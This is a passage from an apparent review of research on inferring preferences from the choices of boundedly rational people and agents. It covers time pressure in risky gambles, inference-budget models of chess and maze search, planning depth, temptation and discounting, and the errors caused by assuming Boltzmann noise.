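where EV is the expected value and SD the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the payoffs are spread. The number *r* is the person's risk preference, and it is negative if she is risk-averse. She chooses gamble *y* over gamble *x* with probability

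$$P(y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{U(y)-U(x)}{\theta}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The number θ sets the size of her errors, so a higher θ has much the same effect as a lower β in the Boltzmann model.

The researchers can tell *r* from θ only if the gambles differ in expected value. Suppose one gamble's standard deviation is 10 units larger than the other's, and a person with time to think has an *r* of −0.4 and a θ of 5. Time pressure might double θ to 10, or it might halve her risk aversion, changing *r* to −0.2.

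| Condition | Riskier gamble chosen, equal expected values | Riskier gamble chosen, expected value 8 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 21% | 79% |
| Hurried, with twice the noise | 34% | 66% |
| Hurried, with half the risk aversion | 34% | 88% |

When the gambles have equal expected values, she chooses the riskier one exactly as often whether haste adds noise to her choices or lowers her risk aversion. When the riskier gamble pays 8 more on average, noise makes her choose it less often, while lower risk aversion makes her choose it more often. The two explanations are hardest to tell apart when the expected values are equal, as they are in many experiments and in most of the choices described above.

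In the first of Olschewski and Rieskamp's experiments, 43 people chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with a 2-second limit and once with a 30-second limit. They took the riskier gamble 36% of the time with the long limit and 40% with the short one. In the second, 60 people chose between more complicated gambles, with up to four possible payoffs each. The short limit was based on each person's practice trials and averaged 4.12 seconds. The share of risky choices rose from 34% to 38% under the short limit.

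Under time pressure, people took the riskier gamble more often when it was a bad deal and less often when it was a good one, as more noise would predict. The estimate of θ rose from 0.15 to 0.32 in the first experiment and from 0.26 to 0.36 in the second, while *r* did not reliably change in either. The shares above, taken alone, could be mistaken for evidence that time pressure makes people less risk-averse.

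The evidence that *r* stayed the same is less precise in the first experiment. There, *r* averaged −0.39, and the 95% interval for the effect of time pressure ranges from a decrease of 0.18 to an increase of 0.12. In the second experiment, *r* averaged −0.57, and the interval includes no change larger than 0.12.

The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was better for anyone who prefers more money to less, because it gave at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. Under time pressure, people chose the worse gamble more often, with the error rate rising from 3.3% to 9.7% when it was the riskier one and from 16.8% to 22.5% when it was the safer one. This is the most direct evidence that haste causes mistakes, because it does not depend on the formula for utility.

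Olschewski and Rieskamp also tested three simpler strategies, which compare the gambles one payoff at a time. Under one rule, a person compares the worst payoffs first and chooses the gamble whose worst payoff is clearly better. If the two are too close, she moves on to the next payoff. The other rules start with the best payoffs or the most likely ones. Under all three, once one payoff decides the choice, a large prize elsewhere cannot change it. Payne, Bettman and Johnson reported in 1988 that people under time pressure are more likely to use simple rules. However, Olschewski and Rieskamp note that most research on such changes did not examine whether risk preferences changed too.

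In the first experiment, the model assigned 4% of people to these rules when they had 30 seconds and 23% when they had two seconds. In the second, the share rose from 21% to 38% under time pressure, though that increase could be due to chance. Starting with the worst payoffs was the most common rule in both experiments, and it usually leads to the safer gamble. Among people who still seemed to weigh everything, choices were noisier under time pressure. Most people therefore seem to have kept the same strategy and carried it out less accurately, while a minority switched to a simpler one.

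### What the separation depends on

The result does not depend much on how the noise is modeled. Olschewski and Rieskamp repeated the analysis with the Boltzmann formula and with a model in which people choose the worse option at a fixed rate, however much worse it is. In every version, time pressure increased noise and left *r* about the same.

The formula for utility is a more doubtful assumption. Because it penalises any spread in the payoffs, it can favour an option that is plainly worse. For example, a gamble that pays 10 units with 90% probability and 20 with 10% probability can never pay less than a certain 10 units. The gamble has an expected value of 11 and a standard deviation of 3, so for a person with an *r* of −0.4, the formula gives it a utility of 9.8 and predicts that they will choose the certain 10. If people do not evaluate gambles this way, the model may count some of their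 considered choices as noise.

How much behavior is attributed to noise rather than strategy depends on which strategies the researchers include. Olschewski and Rieskamp tested only three rules and assumed that each person used a single strategy throughout a condition. If a hurried person weighs everything on some trials and compares only the worst payoffs on others, she may appear in the model as a careful chooser who makes many errors. Roberts and colleagues recorded where people looked, and their data suggest another rule, accepting whichever option is seen first, that choices alone would not reveal.

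No participant in these experiments ended up losing money, so the finding that preferences stay the same may not extend to losses, where Kocher and colleagues found their clearest change.

Missed deadlines are also a problem here, as they were in the sharing experiments. In *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2019) compared people who made risky choices in time with people who did not. They showed that ignoring differences between the two groups leads to very different conclusions about how people perform under pressure. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) replaced fixed deadlines with a monetary cost for each second of thought, so slow participants still made a choice.

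### What an observer can infer from hurried gambles

Suppose an observer sees only a person's hurried choices between a certain amount and a gamble with the same expected value. If she takes the certain amount 60% of the time and her errors are random, she is risk-averse. But the observer cannot tell how strong her preference is without knowing how noisy her choices are. He also needs to know that the layout did not lead her to look at the certain amount first.

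The observer learns more if the expected values vary. In the example with *r* at −0.4, the person is equally likely to choose either gamble when the riskier one pays 4 more on average, whether θ is 5 or 10. The observer can therefore find the extra payment she requires for the extra risk without knowing how noisy her choices are or seeing her choose without time pressure. Greater noise only increases the number of choices he needs to estimate that payment precisely.

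This works only if she is weighing the average payoff against the risk. Suppose she instead compares only the worst payoff of each gamble and chooses the gamble where it is higher. She will take a guaranteed €10 over a 50:50 chance of €9 or €100, and the observer will infer an extreme dislike of risk. He can check whether she is ignoring the larger prize by raising it from €100 to €1,000. If she still takes the €10 every time, she probably is, and he cannot learn from her hurried choices how much risk she would accept for that prize if she considered it.

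## Chess players and planners who stop searching early

The people who chose between gambles could see every payoff on the screen. A chess player can see every piece, but she has to work out where each move leads, and she stops long before following every line to its end. She may miss an excellent move because it takes too much search to find. The Boltzmann model accounts for how much better one option is than another, but not for how hard the better option is to find.

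### Two routes of the same length

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent that moves through mazes containing stars. When the only star is blue, the agent goes to it. When there is also an orange star and the route to it is easy to see, the agent goes to the orange one. In another maze the orange star is no further away, but finding the route takes more search, and the agent settles for the blue star.

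Suppose the agent goes to the orange star 90% of the time in the easy maze and 20% of the time in the hard one. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing orange depend only on β and the values of the two stars, which are the same in both mazes. An observer who has seen each maze equally often will therefore predict 55% for both. If he lets β differ between mazes, he can explain a fall from 90% towards 50%, but not below it. To explain the 20%, he would have to conclude that the agent's preference between the stars changes with the maze.

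A default that favours blue could produce these figures if β were lower in the hard maze. But that model has no measure of how hard a maze is, so the observer would have to choose a β for each maze after seeing what the agent did there.

### A hidden limit on search

Jacob and colleagues instead assume that the agent runs a known search procedure and stops when it has used up its inference budget, the amount of computation it does before acting. The observer cannot see the budget. In their latent inference budget model, the agent draws a budget at each step from a distribution of its own, searches until the budget is gone, and acts on what it has found. With *s* for the situation, *a* for the action, *R* for the rewards and *b* for the budget, the probability of an action is

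$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\,\pi(a \mid s;\,R,\,b)$$

Here *p*ᵢ(*b*) is how often agent *i* has budget *b*, and π is the probability that a search of that length leads to action *a*. The observer adjusts the rewards and the budget distribution together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.

The observer can tell a limited search from a preference for blue by comparing the easy and hard mazes. Suppose the agent takes the orange star 90% of the time when its search finds the route, and always takes the blue one when it does not. If it takes the orange star on 20% of its visits to the hard maze, it searched far enough on 0.20/0.90, or about 22%, of them. The observer needs the easy maze for this calculation, because the 20% alone would also fit an agent that always finds both stars and prefers blue. Varying the difficulty of the search serves the same purpose here as varying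 the time limit did with the puzzles.

The distinction also affects how he should help. An agent that prefers blue needs no help, whereas one that cannot find the orange star would benefit from a hint at the first turning.

### Why one search covers every budget

To compute the sum over budgets, the observer has to know what the agent would do after one step of search, after two, and so on. A search of 20 steps passes through all the shorter searches, so the observer can run it once and note the action the agent would choose after each step. This takes 20 steps, whereas starting afresh for each budget from 1 to 20 would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210.

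This works for anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step and still give an answer. Jacob and colleagues define these as algorithms in which each step starts from the last one's result, takes a fixed amount of time, and leaves something from which the agent can choose an action. Breadth-first search, which looks at every position one move away, then every position two moves away, fits the definition loosely, because the number of positions may grow with each step. The saving remains, since the longest search contains the shorter ones.

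The method does not suit a procedure that gives no usable answer until it finishes. It also requires the observer to know which procedure the agent runs. An observer who assumes the wrong one may mistake a difference in procedure for a difference in effort.

### The simulated maze

Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on agents they had programmed themselves. Each maze had five exits with different rewards. To judge a position it had not yet searched beyond, an agent used a rough estimate,

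$$V(s) = \frac{\sum_i R_i\,e^{-d_i R_i}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i R_i}}$$

where *R*ᵢ is the reward at exit *i* and *d*ᵢ is the distance to it, ignoring walls. The estimate is an average of the rewards in which nearby exits count for more. The agent found the best position it could reach within its budget from each possible first step, then chose among the first steps by the Boltzmann formula with β at 1.

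An agent stands in a straight corridor with an exit worth 2 four steps to the east and an exit worth 1 four steps to the west. If it can search only one step ahead, it estimates the positions to its east and west at 1.27 and 1.00, and goes east 57% of the time. If it searches four steps in each direction, it reaches both exits, compares 2 with 1, and goes east 73% of the time. An observer who applies the Boltzmann model with β = 1 to the choices made with one-step search will conclude that the eastern exit is worth only 0.27 more than the western one.

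The researchers generated routes from five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, fitted several models, and used them to predict the agents' next actions in new situations.

| Model | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|
| No search | 5% |
| Every agent searches 20 steps | 16% |
| Boltzmann, with β inferred | 20% |
| Latent inference budget | 44% |

The budget model also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. The β values fitted with the Boltzmann model did not differ significantly between the agents, even though one agent looked 20 times as far ahead as another.

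Jacob and colleagues note that these were ideal conditions, because the same model that generated the data was then fitted to it. The comparison is also odd because the Boltzmann model was right only 20% of the time, while random guessing among the four directions would be right about 25% of the time. This result may be better evidence of how badly wrong rewards can mislead a prediction than of how much a better account of search adds.

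The agents chose partly at random, so mistakes in the inferred rewards can't explain all of the budget model's remaining errors, although Jacob and colleagues say they do. The paper also doesn't report how close the inferred rewards came to the true ones, which is the result that matters most for learning people's preferences from their choices.

### Predicting moves in online chess

For the chess test, Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about six million moves by human players on the website Lichess. The network estimates how likely a player is to make each move and who is likely to win. The model treats these estimates as the player's first impression and refines them with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines one new position at a time. At each branch, the search favours the move that has done best so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely but the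 search has seldom tried. The inference budget is the number of positions examined.

This comparison replaces the Boltzmann model with a rival that keeps the amount of search fixed and varies the weight of the bonus instead. A player with a very high weight plays her first impression, and one with a weight of zero relies only on what her search has found. Using a smaller set of about 74,000 moves, the researchers fitted both models separately to players grouped by Elo rating (a number that rises with wins and falls with losses), by the opponent's rating, or by time control, the rule that sets how much time the players have.

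| Players grouped by | Rival model | Latent inference budget |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Time control | 43.61% | 44.15% |

The network alone, without any search, predicted 42.06% of moves. Adding the same search of 100 positions for every player raised this to 43.64%, so most of the improvement came from modelling search at all. Inferring budgets for each time control added another 0.54 points, or about 65 of the 12,040 moves in the test, and Jacob and colleagues give no margin of error for this gain. The three groupings produced almost the same accuracy, which suggests that much of the small gain came from letting budgets vary from move to move, regardless of the time control.

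The inferred budgets rose with the time control, from games that last less than half a minute to games of 25 minutes or more, and with the strength of the player and of the opponent, as we would expect if the budget measures how much people search. But players choose their own time controls, and those who like long games may differ from those who like short ones. A stronger player may also get more out of each position she examines, which could raise her inferred budget even if she doesn't search for longer.

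The chess test doesn't measure how well the method infers what people want. Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, and they learned the value of positions beforehand, so they had to infer only the players' budgets. They inferred rewards only in the simulated maze.

In another test, they modelled people who described a colour so that a partner could pick it out from three. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other person would understand. When the researchers grouped pairs of players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and a Boltzmann version 83.9%. When they grouped the games by difficulty, the budget model did worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. The inferred budgets looked sensible, with the weakest players taking words literally, but using budgets hardly improved prediction.

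### What people do with more time to search

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the time limit instead of letting players choose it. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Their model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, explores the most promising continuations first, and drops unpromising ones. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive player would. They measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the model's search.

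Thirty people played the game for five sessions. They planned further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns, and their ratings rose by about 90 points. The researchers estimated that deeper planning contributed 36 of these points and better attention 46.

Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. They planned further ahead when they had more time (p = 0.019), but they did not play better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns at the 20-second limit, which cancelled the benefit of the extra search. An observer who assumed that time affects only the depth of search would have wrongly predicted stronger play.

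It is unclear why people would become less attentive when they have longer to look. Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred both the depth and the oversights from the same moves. If the fitted model searches deeper but the moves are no better, some fault has to offset the extra depth, and that fault might not be inattention. Their other checks support the general picture, as the model's search predicted how long people took over a move (a correlation of 0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54). The absolute depths are less reliable. The model's estimate of four to six moves ahead is higher than players themselves report, partly because its search often continues after its choice has stopped changing.

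Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, come closest to testing the maze example on people. They took two positions that had occurred thousands of times on Lichess. In one, a chess engine (a program that searches through possible moves) finds the best move at once. In the other, the move that looks best at first is wrong, and a search 15 moves deep finds one that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

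Players with longer time controls thought for longer in both positions, and the increase was much larger in the one that rewarded search. Their moves improved only in that position, and the improvement levelled off after the shortest time controls. Weak players gained most, because strong players already found good moves in the fastest games.

If extra time only raised β, players with more time should also have agreed more on their moves. Across all players, the spread of moves stayed about the same, although the strongest players did converge in the harder position. With more time, many players may have switched from a tempting move to a better one without agreeing more overall. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just two positions and the players chose their own time controls.

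### Grandmasters short of time

Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, studied 106,391 tournament moves by players rated at least 2,500, roughly grandmaster level. To separate the effect of the clock from the difficulty of the position, they gave every position to two versions of a chess engine. They used the stronger version to rate each move. The weaker one looked only 12 moves ahead, which made it about as strong as the players, so its choices served as a benchmark for play at that level without time pressure or nerves.

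Players matched the weaker engine's performance on 60% of moves. The researchers compared moves by the same player in the same game, adjusting for the complexity of the position, the move number, and whether the player was ahead. With an extra hour left on the clock, a player was 3.9 percentage points more likely to do better than the engine and 2.5 points less likely to do worse. Time pressure therefore seems to hurt even very strong players. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* also finds that time pressure substantially harms elite players' performance, and treats this as evidence that they depend on deliberate search, since intuition should still work when time is short.

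The time spent on a single move shows the opposite pattern. With each extra minute, a move was 1.5 points more likely to be worse than the engine's and only 0.7 points more likely to be better. These estimates show that slower moves depart from the engine more often, although the paper's abstract states that faster ones do. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that quick moves draw on experience and intuition. Moves may also be quick because the position is easy for a human in ways the engine's measure of complexity misses. Krajbich and colleagues' warning about fast choices in the sharing games therefore applies here too, and thinking longer did not necessarily make the moves worse.

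Players who were ahead by more than half a pawn became 7.9 percentage points more likely to play a worse move than the engine's. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that these players may have preferred safe, simple moves to the strongest ones. An observer who assumes that everyone tries to play the engine's best move would record such a move as an error, or as a sign of a small inference budget, even though the player may have preferred it.

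### Plans that stop halfway

In Jacob and colleagues' model, the agent draws a new budget at every step, whereas people tend to make a plan, follow it for a while and think again when it runs out. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled such a planner in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. The planner draws a random limit on the number of states it will examine, searches until it reaches the limit, and carries out a partial plan towards the most recent promising state. It plans again only when it reaches the end of the plan or something unexpected happens.

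An observer's interpretation of a run of bad moves depends on whether the observer attributes them to separate slips or to one bad plan. Suppose an agent takes six steps in the wrong direction. If each step is a separate slip with a probability of 10%, the run has a one in a million chance of happening, and the observer will look for a different goal that makes the steps sensible. If the agent makes a bad plan 10% of the time and then follows it, one mistake explains all six steps.

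In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tasks, an agent collects keys, opens doors and tries to reach one of three coloured gems. Each key works once. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. A perfect planner who wanted the blue gem would never have opened that door, but the observer in the model infers as soon as the door opens that the agent wants the blue gem.

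The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It discards those that do not match what the agent does and extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole task for every possible goal. In the task with keys and gems, this took an average of 0.86 seconds of computing per step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard method that assumes Boltzmann choices, which still had not reached a solution.

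Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to watch ten of these agents and guess their goals. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average guesses. A Boltzmann model reached only 0.51, even though it was given the agents' routes in advance. This shows that the model's inferences about failed plans resemble those of the eight people, but not that the model is right about human planners.

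Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had five people do the tasks themselves. Three quarters of the way through, the model ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the task with three gems and 73% of the time in the task with five possible words to spell. Both figures are far above chance, but they come from only five people, and the researchers do not report how the Boltzmann model did on the same data.

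Short searches also limit what an observer can learn. The model identified the right gem 73% of the time when simulated agents examined an average of about 38 states per plan, and 53% of the time when they examined about eight. Part of that drop arises because the model was built on the assumption that agents searched for longer. But an agent that plans very little may also not do enough in pursuit of its goal for anyone to recognise it.

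### Foresight that changes with the situation

A person's planning depth may also change from one moment to the next. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* points out that tournament players train themselves to recognise the positions that deserve a long think. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people trace a path through a grid to collect gems, and they have a simpler reason to adapt. Some puzzles can be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while in others this leads to a dead end and a person must plan up to eight gems ahead.

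In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the depth vary in this way. They start from a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight, which can distort the preferences inferred for near-sighted people. In this method, one program imitates the recorded actions, another is trained to distinguish the imitations from the originals, and the second program's output supplies the reward function. Kim and colleagues train several imitators that share one reward function. Each imitator adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another program sets the weight of each imitator in each situation.

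They applied the method to recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road within 30 seconds and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of actions predicted correctly in episodes not used to train the programs.

| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
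| Mixture of depths, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting search depth vary with the situation improved on a fixed mixture by 3.0 points in one task and 4.3 in the other. Copying people's actions without inferring any reward still predicted them best, so someone who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need the method.

The inferred rewards matter more for learning about preferences, and they changed little. They correlated with the rewards from the standard method at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Rewards from repeated runs of the new method correlated with one another only slightly more strongly, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The rewards changed little partly because Kim and colleagues gave all the depths equal weight while inferring the reward and fitted the weights for each situation afterwards. Varying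 foresight therefore improved the predictions but could not alter the reward.

Both methods separated what people wanted from what they did. In the road task, both inferred a higher reward for walking forward than for standing still in all ten kinds of situation the researchers distinguished, including six in which people stood still more often. This is plausible because the task gave points for progress and people had to wait for cars. But nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the agreement between the methods cannot show that either is right.

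The inferred depths are harder to interpret. Near a car, the model gave more weight to short foresight in the crossing task and to long foresight on the highway. These shifts were larger in both tasks for people with higher scores for impulsive movement, though the crossing result could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and on the highway the size of each person's shift varied a good deal between training runs. Kim and colleagues did not vary the time people had to decide, but they suggest using time pressure to test whether the inferred depth measures foresight. If it does, the same person should show a shallower depth when she has less time.

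## Near-sighted demonstrators taken for far-sighted ones

An observer who is wrong about how far ahead a person plans will also be wrong about what she wants. Suppose a demonstrator can walk to a reward of 4 that is two steps away or, in the other direction, to a reward of 10 that is six steps away. She looks only three steps ahead, so she takes the 4. The observer assumes that she has considered both routes to the end, and that each step of delay takes a tenth off a reward's value. If the far reward is worth *R*, he reasons that

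$$R \times 0.9^6 < 4 \times 0.9^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R < \frac{4}{0.9^4} \approx 6.1$$

The observer concludes that the demonstrator values the far reward at less than 6.1, but she would value it at 10 if she knew it was there.

Allowing for random error does not prevent the observer's mistake. Suppose he thinks the far reward is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to the demonstrator, and he uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. He calculates that she would take the near reward 11% of the time if the far one were worth 10, and 90% of the time if it were worth 2. If she takes the near reward once, the probability he assigns to the true value, 10, falls from 50% to 11%. After she makes the same choice three times, it is 0.2%.

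An observer who knew that she looks three steps ahead would stay at 50%, because she would take the near reward whatever the far one was worth. To learn more, he could move the far reward to within three steps of her.

He might also wonder whether she is just impatient. A planner who sees both rewards will take the 4 if each step of delay reduces a reward's value to her by more than about a fifth. Raising the far reward to 100 would distinguish the two explanations. A planner who values a reward 30% less with each step of delay would walk six steps for any reward above 16.7, while the near-sighted demonstrator would still take the 4.

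### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds flaws like these into the observation model. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats the smoking as a preference may predict future smoking well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* at 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The expected utility of action *a* in situation *s*, seen from *d* steps earlier, is

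$$\mathrm{EU}_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + E\big[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where *s′* is the next situation and *a′* is what she expects to do there. A "Naive" planner expects her future self to weigh the options as she does today. A "Sophisticated" planner knows that whatever is close at the time will tempt her.

In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

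Alice's route reveals more about her preferences than where she eats. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 to her, *k* is 1, and the nearest branch of the doughnut shop is four steps away. The café is seven steps away, and the route to it passes a second branch after five. At the start, doughnuts from the nearest branch are worth 6/5, or 1.2, and the café is worth an eighth of its full value, so she sets off for the café only if its full value is above 9.6. One step from the second branch, doughnuts are worth 6/2, or 3, and the café is worth a quarter of its full value, so she stops for doughnuts only if the café's full value is below 12. If she sets off for the café but stops at the second branch, and makes no random errors, an observer who knows *k* can infer that the café's full value is between 9.6 and 12, while one who looks only at where she ate will conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

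Evans and colleagues do not assume that the observer knows *k*. Their program uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise best explain the route. In one test, a simulated person ate doughnuts twice and took Beth's long route to the café on a third occasion. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

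A false belief could also explain Beth's long route. The route passes a noodle shop, and if that shop is closed, she may have been heading there because she thought it was open. We cannot tell from one journey whether she was avoiding doughnuts or looking for noodles.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They showed 120 people earlier trips in which the walker had gone to the café, then asked them to rate explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. People gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. Another 71 people, who had not seen the earlier trips, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for one branch over the other. The program also ranked temptation lower in this case, because temptation explains the routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

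In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. That is close to the program's 0.59 but also compatible with an even split. Even when the program agrees with human judges, its inference could be wrong, since people may misjudge one another. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

A time limit could produce some of these flaws. Foreseeing a temptation takes planning, so a woman in a hurry may behave like Alice even if she would take Beth's route with more time to think. She may also not check whether the noodle shop is open, and so keep a false belief she could have corrected. But a time limit does not explain hyperbolic discounting, because the smoker has all day to reconsider.

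A demonstrator's flaws can also fade while the observer is watching. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators who are still learning to act well in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They prove that some methods of inferring preferences have guarantees in this setting, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### Eight ways to change the planning equation

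How much harm a wrong assumption does may depend on the flaw. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared eight flaws by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation to a perfect planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,V(s')\,\big]$$

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward *r* to the value of the next situation multiplied by the discount factor γ, and averages over what might happen. It then takes the best result across all actions. A computer can solve the equation by starting with every value at zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each repetition extends the planning one step further ahead.

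| Flaw | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Random error (Boltzmann) | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to a power *n*, then rescaled |
| Optimism or pessimism | Outcomes become more or less probable according to their value |
| Prospect bias | Large rewards and losses shrink, and losses get a separate weight |
| Extremal | The best single reward on the route counts, not the sum |
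| Myopic discount | γ is lower |
| Myopic value iteration | The calculation stops after *h* repetitions |
| Hyperbolic discounting | A divisor that grows with future value replaces γ |

Under the illusion of control, for example, a demonstrator with *n* = 2 treats an 80% chance of success as 94%. The demonstrator who took the 4 has the flaw called myopic value iteration, with *h* = 3.

The experiments on hurried people suggest which of these flaws haste could cause, although Chan and colleagues did not study time limits. The snack choices became noisier, and the players of the four-in-a-row game planned less far ahead. A hurried person might also consider only the most likely outcome or the largest reward, because both take less calculation. There is less reason to expect haste to change discounting or the weight given to losses, since these describe what a person cares about, but Kocher's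 students did treat losses differently under a four-second limit.

Chan and colleagues simulated all the demonstrators in the study because they could not assign flaws to real people and would have had no independent record of what those people wanted. They created 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule.

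The observer's score is his log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability he ends up giving to the true reward function. Lower scores are better. An observer who ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 reward functions as equally likely would score 4.16, so a score above that means watching the demonstrator made him worse informed.

### The cost of treating a flaw as noise

When the observer wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model with β at 10, his log loss rose so much that he could have done better by ignoring the demonstrations. Assuming the wrong model mattered far more than which flaw the demonstrator had. Chan and colleagues found similar harm in a driving simulation.

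With the two rewards, for example, an observer who thinks the far one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 starts with a log loss of 0.69. The near-sighted demonstrator takes the 4 either way, so after three choices the observer is almost certain that the far reward is worth 2. The log loss is then 6.3 if the true value is 10 and almost zero if it is 2. The average is 3.1, more than four times the starting loss.

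Part of the error comes from the observer's overconfidence. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 and did not let the observer lower it when the behaviour looked odd. With β at 0.1 in the example, three choices would lower the observer's probability for the true value only from 50% to 35%. However, a low β only delays the error. After 50 such choices, the odds against the true value would be about 40,000 to 1.

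More encouragingly, the observer often did much better than with the Boltzmann model if he knew the type of flaw but was wrong about its strength. This makes sense for planning depth. If he thinks the demonstrator looks four or five steps ahead when she looks only three, he still knows that she cannot see a reward six steps away. He goes wrong only if he thinks she looks at least six steps ahead.

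Even the type did not have to be exactly right. Chan and colleagues had the observer assume a low discount factor when the demonstrator really stopped planning after *h* steps, and also tested the reverse. Both versions did better than the Boltzmann model. In the example, an observer who assumes that rewards lose half their value with each step will correctly conclude that the far reward is worth less than 4/0.5⁴, or 64, though this is not very informative.

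These results come from small artificial environments, and having the right type was enough in many cases but not all. The next section covers proofs of how large such errors can become in general.

Many methods still use Boltzmann noise. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) teach a robot arm household tasks from one to three demonstrations. Their system proposes short programs that describe what the demonstrator might have intended, then scores each by how rational the demonstration would be given that intention. It models errors in movement with a Boltzmann formula. This assumption may do little harm here, because someone who calmly shows a robot how to put utensils in a pot can plan the whole task, but it would be riskier if the demonstrator were rushing.

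### Why a known flaw can reveal more than perfect planning

In the random environments, Chan and colleagues also gave the observer the correct model of each flaw. With 30 steps of behaviour, the observer learned more from the flawed demonstrator than from a perfect planner for at least one strength of every flaw except prospect bias, or seven of the eight. The researchers had expected the observer to learn most from perfect planners.

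Perfect planners often do the same thing whatever the rewards are. Suppose one action earns θ, a whole number from 1 upwards, and the other earns nothing. A perfect planner always takes the first, so her behaviour shows only that θ is positive. A Boltzmann chooser takes it with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\theta}}$$

which is different for every θ. With β at 1, she takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. An observer who knew β and her exact probability could work out θ. Chan and colleagues use this example to prove that a Boltzmann chooser can reveal everything about the rewards when a perfect planner reveals nothing.

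The proof assumes that the observer knows the probability, but in practice he must estimate it from choices. With θ at 9 she makes a mistake about once in 8,100 choices, and with θ at 10 about once in 22,000, so he would need a very long record to tell these values apart. He would also need to know β from some other source.

Systematic flaws can reveal rewards in the same way, by making behaviour depend on them. In a small grid with an icy hole, a perfect planner always walks around the hole to a reward of 4, whether a closer reward is worth 1 or 0. A planner who looks only five steps ahead goes to the closer reward if it is worth 1, so an observer can tell from her route which it is worth.

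The driving simulation has a similar result. A driver wants both to merge between two slower cars in another lane and to keep up her speed, and the observer must work out which of four weights she puts on speed. Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead she planned. The table gives the geometric average of the probability that the observer finally assigns to the true weight. It also shows how closely the weights from a second, approximate method match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

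| Steps planned ahead | Probability of the true weight | Match from the second method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

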